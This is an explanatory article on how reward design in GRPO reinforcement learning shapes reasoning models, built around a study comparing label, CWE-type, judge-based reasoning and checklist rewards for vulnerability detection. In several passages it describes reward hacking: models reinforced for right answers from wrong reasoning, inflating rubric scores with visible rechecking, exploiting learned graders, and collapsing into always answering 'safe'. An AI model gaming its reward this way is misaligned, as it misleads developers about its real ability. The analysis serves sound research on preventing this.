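# How detailed should the reward be? Label, taxonomy, reasoning and specification rewards in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

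## How a reward changes a model, and three meanings of granularity

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a problem, a grader scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use it to improve models at tasks that take many steps of reasoning, such as mathematics, programming and finding security flaws in code. The score is called the reward. It is nearly all the information about quality that the model receives, so what the grader checks matters a lot. Some graders check only the final answer. Others give partial credit for a near miss, assess the explanation as well, or apply criteria written for that one problem. People call these rewards more or less "granular", but the word has at least three meanings, which are easier to separate once it is clear how a reward changes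 a model.

A model usually reaches this stage after some earlier training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Tuning on human preferences comes next, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer supplies the score. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to such training, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

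SFT gives the model only examples to copy, so the model gets no practice in telling valid outputs from flawed ones (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026, *From SFT to RL*). Reinforcement learning provides that practice. Developers still tend to run SFT first, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least occasionally.

### From a prompt to an update

Suppose we prompt a model with a C function that copies a user's text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the text's length, and ask whether the code contains a vulnerability. It does, because a long enough input will overflow the block.

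Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, begins by having the current model answer this prompt several times. Each complete response, reasoning included, is a rollout. Suppose there are eight, and two of them conclude that the function is vulnerable while six call it safe. A grader that checks only the verdict gives the two a reward of 1 and the six a reward of 0. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that rollout scored than the others in its group:

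A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight rewards. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero (here, 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 ≈ 0).

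The last step updates the model. The model wrote each rollout one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. For each token, the algorithm computes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely in its context. It multiplies this gradient by the rollout's advantage, averages over all tokens and rollouts, and takes a small step. This makes tokens from the two correct rollouts more likely and tokens from the six others less likely. *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of training methods treats SFT as the case where the multiplier is 1 for every token of every example. GRPO also limits how much an update can gain from shifting any one token's probability, and its original version adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, but neither feature changes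 the advantages.

The advantages depend only on relative scores. Li and colleagues reward a correct verdict with +1 and a wrong one with −1. In the example, the mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Comparison within the group also reduces the hardware needed. The older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward, and Lambert notes that GRPO does without this network by comparing rewards with the group's average.

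Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts in training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the combined push from one prompt is the average direction of the correct rollouts minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G for k correct rollouts out of G. With eight rollouts, it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 for two successes and 0.33 for one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which squares the multiplier, so a group with one success counts for 44% as much as an evenly split one instead of 66%. Lambert sees a drawback to each choice. Dividing tilts training toward problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, while not dividing gives less weight to a hard problem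 with one success, which may be just the one worth learning from.

If all eight rollouts label the function safe, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt has no effect on the model. The same happens when all eight are right. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. When a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, this is under 1% on a problem the model solves 50% of the time and about 66% on a problem it solves 5% of the time.

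Silent groups waste the computing time used to generate them, and on easy problems they become more common as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, keeps sampling prompts until it has a full batch of groups that each contain both right and wrong answers. Verma recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, because a scale with more levels can give different scores to different wrong answers. Partial credit helps only when the wrong answers differ in a way that the scale measures.

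### One score for every token

Both correct rollouts in the example have an advantage of +1.73, which applies to every token in them. The sentence that spots the missing length check gets the same advantage as a restatement of the question or a mistaken aside about another variable. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive from first principles that when the only reward comes at the end of a response, GRPO's advantage doesn't depend on a token's position. GRPO can distinguish better rollouts from worse ones, but not the better parts of a single rollout from the worse parts.

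*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the credit assignment problem as determining which actions are responsible for the observed rewards. The problem gets harder as responses get longer. According to Zhang's survey of the problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a typical response is about 500 tokens for a grade-school mathematics question and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. A single reward for one of these longer responses has to cover hundreds of separate steps, some of them wrong.

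Uniform credit can still teach a model which steps help. Filler appears in both failed and successful rollouts, so over many groups the updates that raise and lower its probability tend to cancel, while a step that makes success more likely appears more often in successful rollouts. In statistical terms, the final reward is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of what each token contributed, and more rollouts reduce the noise.

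More rollouts, however, do not fix a poor check. If the grader checks only the verdict, a lucky guess meets the criterion for reward, and even perfect credit assignment would reinforce guessing. A reward can therefore be faulty in two separate ways, by crediting the wrong part of the response or by measuring the wrong thing.

### Three meanings of granularity

"Granularity" can refer to what the grader checks, how many values the score can take, or which part of the output receives the score. A designer can change any of these without changing the others.

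For the vulnerable function, a grader could check the verdict alone, the type of flaw named, the cause given, or a list of criteria written for that piece of code. Li and colleagues compare all four kinds of reward. A short program can check a verdict against a stored label, but it can't tell whether an explanation has found the real cause, so for that developers use a judge, a language model that grades responses. The judge receives grading instructions, the response and usually reference material, which in Li and colleagues' set-up is the public description of the vulnerability and the code change that fixed it. A judge can make mistakes, and its grade for the same response may vary between runs. Lambert mentions that a common precaution against this variation is to set the judge's sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero.

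Suppose one of the two correct rollouts bases its verdict of "vulnerable" on the missing length check, and the other bases it on a harmless pointer. The second is an unsound correct answer, meaning a right verdict reached by wrong reasoning. The table gives the advantages for the same eight rollouts under three graders. The first checks only the verdict, the second is a judge that gives 1 for the right cause and 0 otherwise, and the third is a judge that uses a rubric, or weighted list of criteria. The rubric scores are invented for illustration.

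| Rollouts | Verdict only: reward | Advantage | Cause: reward | Advantage | Rubric: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, right cause (1) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +2.65 | 0.9 | +2.39 |
| Right verdict, wrong cause (1) | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.4 | +0.77 |
| Wrong verdict (6) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.53 |

When the reward checks the cause, training weakens the lucky guess instead of strengthening it, even though the reward still takes the same two values. The rubric makes finer distinctions, but the lucky guess still has a positive advantage because its score of 0.4 is well above the average of this weak group. In a group where most rollouts scored 0.9, the same response would have a negative advantage.

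The verdict-only column also shows how reward hacking begins. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at the task the score stands for, and it can happen without any intention on the model's part. Some rollouts happen to score well for a bad reason, and the update makes them more common in the next groups. Lambert argues that a reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that hard optimization exposes the differences between the two. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that uses faulty logic to name a common flaw, such as a buffer overflow, and is often right. Richer checks can also be hacked. According to Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, rubric scores tend to reward visible effort such as rechecking earlier steps, so a model can raise its score by rechecking more without reaching a better answer.

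The number of values a reward can take is a separate choice from how much the grader checks. The judge of causes in the table reads a whole explanation and returns one of two numbers. Verma does the opposite when a model has to mark an object in a picture. The grader checks only the final answer, and the reward is the area where the model's box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover, so it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

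A reward with more possible values does not always give a finer signal, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but one is a near miss that earns half a mark. The mean is 0.0625, the standard deviation is about 0.165, and the near miss gets an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a fully correct answer would get if the other seven scored zero. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with groups of two rollouts whose reward is the sum of two pass-or-fail checks. Totals of 0 and 1, of 0 and 2, and of 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (The paper uses the sample formula for the standard deviation; the formula used above gives −1 and +1 each time.) In-between values change the relative advantages only when a group contains at least three different scores, as in the rubric column of the table.

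Adding scores together also loses information because two responses can fail on different criteria and reach the same total, and GRPO then gives them identical advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026), a system for training models to write image captions, avoids this by normalizing each kind of reward within the group before adding the rewards together.

Which tokens receive the score is independent of both, and can change while the rubric stays the same. Xie and colleagues object that methods built on detailed rubrics usually merge the verdicts on all the criteria into one number for the whole response. A judge may check a dozen criteria and find a specific error in the fourth of twelve steps, but after the merge that step has the same advantage as the eleven sound ones. Their own method, a form of step reward, has the judge attach each criterion to the reasoning step it concerns and gives the resulting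 score only to that step's tokens.

Individual steps can also be scored without a more detailed check. After each reasoning step, *GRPO-VPS* (2026) measures the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. Each step gets its own score, even though nobody grades the reasoning and the only reference is the final answer. PPO assigns credit to single tokens. Its second network estimates the expected reward at every position in the response, so two tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages even when the grader supplied one number at the end.

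## An experiment that compares four reward designs

Li and colleagues trained one small model four times on the same vulnerability-detection data, each time with a different reward, so this is a fairly direct test of how much it matters what the grader checks. They published the experiment in February 2026 and have since revised the paper. The two versions give different accounts of what happened under one of the four rewards.

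### The task and the starting model

The model reads a function written in C or C++ and decides whether it contains a vulnerability. It also gets the code the function relies on, such as type definitions, global variables and the functions it calls, because a check that looks missing may be in that code.

The functions come in pairs, with one version from before developers fixed a publicly documented flaw and one from after. The two may differ by only a line or two, so a model that merely recognises risky-looking code will give both the same answer. The data cover 775 software projects. Li and colleagues split the functions by date, with 15,594 for training and 1,970 (985 pairs) for the final test.

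Each flaw has a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that arranges software weaknesses in a tree, from broad categories down to specific mistakes. For example, CWE-416 is "use after free", where a program uses memory it has already released. Its parent, CWE-825, covers any use of a pointer that is no longer valid.

A patched function no longer has its known flaw, but it may have others that nobody has recorded. If the model reports a different problem in it, we can't tell from the data whether the report is right. The four rewards don't all score such reports the same way.

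The experiment trains Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the model went through SFT on explanations from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. This teacher analysed each function eight times without being shown the answer, and a judge removed the analyses that got the cause wrong. Li and colleagues also tried showing the teacher the answer and prompting it to write as though it had worked everything out from the code. The student trained on those explanations was much worse and tended to cite the identifiers of irrelevant vulnerabilities. The teacher had used facts that were not in the code, and the student learned to make up similar ones.

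The amount of SFT limits what any reward can achieve afterwards. GRPO did far worse without SFT, but too much SFT also hurt. After five passes through the SFT data, GRPO ended with an F1 score about 8.5% lower than it reached from the other starting points. (F1 combines the share of real flaws that the model finds with the share of its reports that are right.) Li and colleagues think heavy SFT makes the model's responses too similar, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

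### Four ways to score a response

The detection reward is a label reward. It is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. Patched functions are labelled as having no flaw, so any report of a flaw in one receives −1, even if the flaw is real.

The prediction reward uses the CWE tree. On a vulnerable function, a response earns +1 if the types it lists include the correct one or its direct parent. If the true type is CWE-416, then CWE-416 and its parent, CWE-825, pass. Categories further up the tree fail, and so does CWE-415 ("double free"), which shares a parent with CWE-416. On a patched function, the matching rule accepts a verdict of "safe" or an unrelated type and rejects a type that matches the old flaw.

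The reasoning reward comes from a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which compares the root cause in the response with the reference material. On a vulnerable function, a response gets +1 if it identifies the right cause, and −1 if it gives the wrong cause or calls the function safe. On a patched function, a response is penalized only if it claims that the old flaw, with exactly the same cause, is still there. Under the judge's instructions, an out-of-bounds access at a different place in the code does not count as the old flaw, even if the old flaw was also an out-of-bounds access.

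For the specification reward, GPT-OSS-120B first writes a checklist for every function. It sees the code, the public description of the vulnerability, the developer's message and the lines that the fix changed. The checklist for a vulnerable function has three items:

1. the response names the right type of flaw;
2. it quotes the code responsible, which the generator takes from the lines that the fix removed;
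3. it explains what triggers the flaw.

The checklist for a patched function mirrors this. The response must not report the old flaw, and it should quote the safeguard that the fix added and explain why the safeguard works. One weakness of the recipe is that many fixes add a missing check without removing anything, so the generator has to work out which line a response should quote.

The judge then marks a response against the checklist, and the marks combine into one reward:

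R = 0.4 r₁ + 0.2 r₂ + 0.4 r₃

Here r₁ is +1 or −1 for the first item, while r₂ and r₃ are 1 for full success on the other two and 0 for failure. The judge can also mark those two as partially correct. Li and colleagues describe a gate that counts the second and third items only if the first one passes, but their printed formula omits it. A response that quotes the right line and explains the trigger but misnames the flaw scores −0.4 with the gate and 0.2 without it. The reasoning reward would probably give the same response full marks, because its judge checks the cause and not the name.

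Li and colleagues call this a process reward, but it produces a single number for the whole response. *VULPO* (2025), an earlier system for the same task, also rewards several aspects of a vulnerability report.

### One function under all four rewards

The following example is invented, but it follows a case in the paper where a developer forgot to check for a NULL pointer. A function requests memory to hold a name. If the request fails, it gets back NULL, a pointer to nothing, and the function uses the pointer without checking. The correct type is CWE-476, NULL pointer dereference. Suppose the model gives four responses:

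- (a) calls the function safe;
- (b) calls it vulnerable because of an integer overflow that isn't there;
- (c) reports a NULL pointer dereference but blames a different pointer, which can never be NULL;
- (d) reports the unchecked pointer and explains how the request can fail.

The first three rewards can only be +1 or −1. The specification rewards are −0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The table gives the resulting advantages.

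| Response | Detection | Prediction | Reasoning | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Safe | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.93 |
| (b) Vulnerable, wrong type | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.93 |
| (c) Right type, wrong cause and place | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| (d) All correct | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.44 |

Under the detection reward, (b), (c) and (d) have the same advantage, so two of the three responses that training strengthens reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. The prediction reward weakens (b) but gives (c) and (d) the same advantage, and only the reasoning reward gives (d) a higher advantage than all the other responses.

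The specification reward ranks (d) above (c), but (c) can still have a positive advantage, like the lucky guess under the rubric in the previous section. This happens whenever the group's average reward is below 0.4. The average will often be that low on vulnerable functions, because the model after SFT finds the target flaw with the right cause in only 17% of them.

The extra credit can help on harder problems. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight are like (a) and one is like (c). The reasoning reward gives all eight −1, so the group provides no training signal. The specification reward gives (c) an advantage of +2.65. This could move the model towards the right answer, because a model that looks for NULL pointers is more likely to find the unchecked one. It could also teach the model to report NULL pointers out of habit. The patched version of the function discourages this habit,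 because the same report there fails the first item on the checklist and scores −0.4.

### Results

The detection reward left the model worse than it was after SFT. The reasoning and specification rewards improved it steadily, and the specification reward ended slightly ahead. According to the revised version, the model trained with the prediction reward collapsed into answering "safe".

In the first version, the SFT model had an F1 of 28.26%. GRPO with the detection reward lowered it to 22.24%, while the reasoning reward raised it to 34.36% and the specification reward to 35.98%. For the prediction reward, that version reports a gain of about 2% over SFT and mentions no collapse. The prediction reward does poorly in both accounts, but only a collapse would suggest that checking the type is harmful.

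Li and colleagues also use a stricter measure, P-Pass@1. It is the share of pairs for which the model, given one response to each version, finds the flaw in the vulnerable version, with the correct cause, and does not report that flaw in the patched version. Qwen3-4B scored 7.45% before this training, 14.95% after SFT and 21.08% after GRPO. The final score is close to the 21.55% of its much larger teacher, but the model still fails on nearly four pairs in five.

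The gain came with more false alarms. In the first version's results, GRPO raised the share of vulnerable functions in which the model found the flaw from 17% to 24%. The share of patched functions in which it wrongly reported the old flaw also rose, from about 5% to roughly 8%.

#### MARCO as a second test of label rewards

For a comparison with earlier work, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a method they call MARCO, which scored 11.52% on P-Pass@1. They attribute the low score to a reward that checks only the verdict. But the original method, described by Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) in *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewards more than the verdict. It gives 4 points for the right verdict, 4 for following the required format and up to 5 for the length of the explanation. It adds a point if the explanation contributes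 something beyond the verdict, and cancels the whole reward if the explanation's last step doesn't fit the verdict. The reward doesn't check whether the explanation is true, but it combines a label reward with several rewards for form, and either part could have caused the poor result.

The starting point may also differ, because Simoni and colleagues apply GRPO without an SFT stage. If the comparison followed that procedure, MARCO improved the model from 7.45% to 11.52%, and the resulting model fell short of the SFT model partly because it was not trained on the teacher's explanations. That result would count much less against label rewards than the fall in F1 from 28.26% to 22.24%, which is better evidence because only the reward changed.

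Simoni and colleagues had good results by their own measure, which scores only the verdict and not the cause. On test functions from the same dataset as the training data, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.52 to 0.67 in average F1 over the two classes. Its explanations also became more similar to the official CWE description of the true flaw, with the similarity score for out-of-bounds writes rising from 41 to 48. So a reward that doesn't check the cause does not always make explanations worse. But an explanation can resemble the general description of a type of flaw and still blame the wrong line, the kind of error a judge of causes would catch.

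#### Dropping the easiest and hardest problems

In another experiment, this one on silent groups, Li and colleagues removed every pair that the SFT model had got right in either none or all of eight attempts. Training became more efficient, but P-Pass@1 fell to 16.02%, compared with 18.77% with the full data.

A likely reason is that the filter's success rate is a poor guide to whether GRPO can learn from a pair. The filter counts a pair as solved only when the model gets both versions right. If the model always misses the flaw in the vulnerable version, the pair's success rate is zero, but the model's responses to the patched version may still be a mixture of right and wrong, which GRPO can learn from. The filter also uses the model as it was before GRPO, and a function the model can't solve at the start may become solvable halfway through training.

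With the filtered data, moving from easy to hard problems did not help (15.71%), but putting both versions of a function into the same training batch raised the score to 17.07%.

### How often the cheaper checks mislead

Li and colleagues graded 400 Qwen3-4B responses to vulnerable functions on verdict, vulnerability type and cause. The verdict was right in 138. Only 16 of those named an acceptable type, and only 7 of the 16 gave the right cause. A diagram in the paper's first version gives the total number with the right cause, regardless of type, as 25.

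By these counts, the detection reward would have given +1 to 138 responses, 113 of which (82%) had the correct answer but an unsound explanation. With so many unsound explanations rewarded, it is not surprising that the model's explanations fail to improve.

The type check is much stricter but not much more accurate. It would have given +1 to 16 responses, 9 of them unsound, and −1 to 18 of the 25 that had found the real cause. (The text beside the diagram gives 6.6% as the share of mismatched types that came with the right cause, which would be 8 responses instead of 18, so at least one figure is wrong.) Some mismatches are unavoidable because one mistake can have several reasonable names. A missing length check could be classified as improper input validation or as an out-of-bounds write, which are in different parts of the tree. A rule that accepts only the exact type and its immediate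 relatives will then reject a good answer.

### Why training can end at "safe"

Some arithmetic helps to explain the collapse under the prediction reward. Let h be the hit rate, the share of vulnerable functions on which the model earns +1, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of patched functions on which it earns −1. The average reward is h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 on vulnerable functions and (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f on patched ones. Since the data contain equal numbers of each, the overall average is

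½(2h − 1) + ½(1 − 2f) = h − f

A model that always answers "safe" has h = 0 and f = 0, so its average reward is 0. Any model whose false-alarm rate is higher than its hit rate would get a higher average reward by always answering "safe".

Under the reasoning reward, the SFT model starts above this threshold, so defaulting to "safe" would lower its reward. Its results on the test pairs give h = 17.3% and f = 5.4%, for an average reward of about +0.12. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, h is 8.6% and f is 4.9%, so the margin is under 0.04.

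Under the prediction reward, fewer responses earn +1 on vulnerable functions, because many that find the right cause give a type that the rule rejects. In the sample, the hit rate by type was 4% (16/400). False alarms probably also become more common, assuming that training applies the same rule to patched functions as Li and colleagues apply in evaluation. If the model reports an out-of-bounds write somewhere else in a patched function, the type check counts it as the old flaw, while the judge of causes does not. These changes could easily eliminate the margin of 0.04. The SFT model starts from a better position than the untrained one, but the paper does not report its rates by type, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

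GRPO's comparison within groups adds to the problem. If each response to the vulnerable version has a 4% chance of naming an acceptable type, all eight responses in a group will fail about 72% of the time. Wrong reports of a flaw then get the same reward as "safe", and the group provides no training signal. The patched version still provides one. If seven responses call it safe and one reports a matching type, the seven have an advantage of +0.38 and the one has −2.65. Many of the updates therefore push the model towards "safe", and few push it back. Once every response is "safe", no group provides a signal and training can't undo the collapse.

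With a pure detection reward, a model can settle just as stably on always answering "vulnerable". It then has h = 1 and f = 1, so its average reward is again 0. Simoni and colleagues saw this happen with an early version of their reward, which added the points for form and verdict with equal weights. Two of their models learned the format perfectly and then called every function vulnerable, for an accuracy of 50%. One was the Qwen model, which had leaned the other way before training and recognised only 19% of vulnerable functions. A response could earn up to 10 points for form but only 4 for the verdict, so the verdict may have had little influence on which responses scored higher. They fixed the problem by giving form 90% of the weight at first and reducing that to as little as 20% once the model had learned the format.

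If the specification reward applies the same weights to patched functions, a bare "safe" scores 0.4 there and −0.4 on vulnerable functions, which averages to 0 as before. A "safe" that quotes the new safeguard and explains why it works scores 1.0. A model that did this on every patched function but never found a flaw would average (1.0 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. This is a possible loophole, though the model would at least have to learn to recognise safeguards, and Li and colleagues report no such collapse. The specification reward also makes patched functions more informative, since responses that all say "safe" can now get different scores.

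### How accurate the judge is

The reasoning and specification rewards depend on accurate grades from the judge. To choose a judge, Li and colleagues had three candidates grade 400 responses from Qwen3-4B to vulnerable functions, then checked the grades by hand. GPT-4.1 mini made 59 errors, GPT-OSS-20B made 5 and GPT-OSS-120B made 1. GPT-4.1 mini's errors were mostly on responses that named the right or a similar type of flaw but explained it incorrectly, like response (c) in the example. With a judge that makes this mistake, the reasoning reward does little more than check the type of flaw.

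GPT-4.1 mini misjudged 59 of 400 responses, about 15%, each time by accepting a wrong response. Nearly all the responses were wrong, so these errors could make up most of its positive rewards. If this sample was like the other 400, with about 25 correct responses, GPT-4.1 mini would have accepted about 84, and 70% of its positive rewards would have gone to wrong responses.

GPT-OSS-120B judges so well because it is given the answer. When it had to find the flaws itself, without reference material, it got only 22% of pairs right. Grading against a known fix is much easier than finding the flaw, so a judge with modest ability at a task can still supply a useful reward for it.

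The check has some gaps. About two-thirds of responses like these call a vulnerable function safe, which any competent judge can mark as wrong, so a sample of 400 contains far fewer than 400 hard decisions. The sample also comes from the model before training. Over days of training, GRPO makes whatever the judge accepts more common, so if the judge misses a certain kind of error, later responses are more likely to contain it. The revised version offers some reassurance on this point, because an independent judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B at a kappa of 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

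### What the comparison leaves open

The main contrast looks solid. In the first version of the paper, the reasoning reward beats the detection reward by 12 points of F1, far more than chance variation in the test set could produce. However, Li and colleagues tested only one four-billion-parameter model, on C and C++ code, and a single run can take several days. They expect the conclusions to generalize and have published their code so that others can check.

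The contrast also depends on the measure of success. The standard evaluation tests whether the model's root cause is right, using the same judge and instructions as the reasoning reward. The reasoning reward therefore trains the model for almost exactly what the evaluation measures, unlike the detection reward. This may be the right test for a security engineer, since a warning that blames the wrong line is of little use. But the result doesn't show that the detection reward made verdicts worse, because a model's verdicts can improve while its explanations deteriorate. Comparing all four models on verdicts alone would show whether that happened here.

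The evaluation and the reasoning reward also don't penalize a model for reporting extra flaws. A response to a vulnerable function passes if any flaw it lists is right, and a response to patched code can report unrelated flaws without penalty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their precision figures are therefore an upper bound. The reasoning reward also does nothing during training to discourage a model from adding imaginary flaws to a correct finding.

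The specification reward's advantage over the reasoning reward is much less certain. The difference is 1.6 points of F1, and the four-way comparison appears only in a chart, without a table of results or margins of error. With 985 vulnerable functions in the test set, sampling error could move a hit rate of 24% by about 1.4 points in either direction, although part of that error is common to both models. Filtering the data changed F1 by 4.5 points, nearly three times the difference between the two rewards.

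It is also unclear which of the two rewards produced the final model. Li and colleagues use the reasoning reward as their default because checklists take extra work to design and generate, and it is also the recommended option in the published training code. But according to the revised version, the final model, which scored 21.08% on pairs, was trained with the specification reward. The final model in the first version scored 19.28%. If only the reward changed, the checklists would account for the gain of about 1.8 points, but other things may also have changed. A hosting company's description of the released model, *OpenVul Qwen3 4B GRPO* (2026), does not include the reward used to train it.

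Even a reliable difference between the specification and reasoning rewards would be hard to interpret. The specification reward checks more things, uses criteria written for each function and can take more values, and any of these could account for a gain. Testing the effect of the extra values alone would take little work. The judge of causes already distinguishes a wrong cause from a wrong verdict, but both receive the same reward in training. Giving a wrong cause an intermediate reward would add values without adding checklists.

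The prediction reward uses the CWE tree only to decide what counts as a match, and then returns +1 or −1, so it doesn't test partial credit either. A reward that fell gradually with distance in the tree would treat double free as a near miss for use after free, and could give different scores to responses that all get −1 here. The collapse into "safe" is therefore evidence against a strict pass-or-fail match on types, but it provides little evidence about graded credit.

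All four rewards give one score to the whole response, so the experiment doesn't test step rewards. Li and colleagues attribute their better results to more reliable credit assignment, but GRPO spreads the score over the tokens in the same way in all four runs, so the improvement was in the choice of which responses to reward.

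## Rewarding only the final answer

The detection reward in that experiment was a label reward, which is the simplest and most common design. A program extracts the final answer from a response, checks it and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Papers also call this an outcome reward, and use RLVR to mean reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For a mathematics problem, the prompt usually tells the model to put its answer in a box so that the grading program can extract it. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) also accept an answer after a marker or in an ordinary closing phrase, and count any number within 0.00001 of the stored answer as correct. For code, the program runs the response against test cases.

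Such rules are simple but brittle, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because a model can solve a problem correctly and write the answer in a form that doesn't match the rule. Many systems therefore add symbolic simplification, so that equivalent expressions are treated as the same. Answer keys also miss valid answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), human annotators reviewed 52 answers that the key had rejected but a language model had accepted, and judged 44 correct.

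### How it became the default

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with no SFT. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the responses grew longer and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward had no term for either habit.

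DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining a grader takes a lot of computing power. Checking against a stored answer requires no retraining, and a more persuasive response doesn't make a wrong number match. DeepSeek later used learned graders to make the model more helpful in general conversation, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

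The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers fixed that in the full DeepSeek-R1 with example responses and an extra reward for keeping to one language, though this reward made the model slightly less accurate. A label reward does nothing to correct a habit that doesn't change how often the answer is right.

### How often a label rewards bad reasoning

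A label reward gives full marks to a response with the right final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a small model. The problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead described a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied that by an unexplained 1/8, and also got 32.

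How common are such cases among the responses that earn a reward? Suppose that a share s of rollouts reasons soundly and always reaches the right answer, while the others reach it at a rate g. The rewarded rollouts then consist of s sound ones and (1 − s)g unsound ones, so the sound share is

s / (s + (1 − s)g)

If s is 0.2 and g is about 0.5, as on a yes/no question, the sound share is 33%, which means two of every three rewarded rollouts reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. With the same s, if faulty reasoning reaches the right answer only once in a thousand attempts, the sound share is 99.6%. The table gives more cases.

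| Share of rollouts that reason soundly | g = 0.5 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 4% | 8% | 17% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 50% |

Selecting by the label multiplies the odds that a rollout is sound by 1/g. When g is 0.5, the odds only double. If one rollout in a thousand was sound initially, even a factor of 1,000 raises the odds to just about 1 to 1. In the previous section's sample of 400 vulnerability reports, s was about 6% and g about 30%, so most of the correct verdicts had unsound explanations.

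Estimating g as one divided by the number of possible answers works only for blind guessing, and a model's errors aren't blind guesses. *ContextRL* (2026) shows a model choosing the right option in a multiple-choice physics question after misreading two repelling magnets as attracting. A partly correct analysis can rule out some options, and a model may also half-remember the answer.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* by making a four-billion-parameter model answer competition problems without reasoning. They collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

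Mang and colleagues think memorization is a likely cause. The model may have seen the question and its answer in pretraining, and can recall the number but not the derivation. These rates are for 64 guesses, so g for a single response is lower, but it could still be far above one in a thousand. If partial recall raises g to 0.3, the sound share at s = 0.2 falls from 99.6% to 45%.

### One bit per response

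A pass/fail score conveys at most one bit of information, however long the response. It conveys less when the result is predictable. For a pass rate p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates how much information each score carries in a group of eight rollouts: 1 bit if four pass, 0.81 bits if two or six pass, and 0.54 bits if one or seven pass. A score carries 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%, and none in a silent group, where all the scores are the same.

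Only some of the information in the score is about the reasoning. In the yes/no example with s = 0.2, 60% of rollouts pass, and each score carries 0.97 bits. Of these, 0.80 bits reflect which unsound rollouts guessed right, leaving 0.17 bits to distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. With g = 0.001, the score carries less information, 0.72 bits, but nearly all of it is about soundness.

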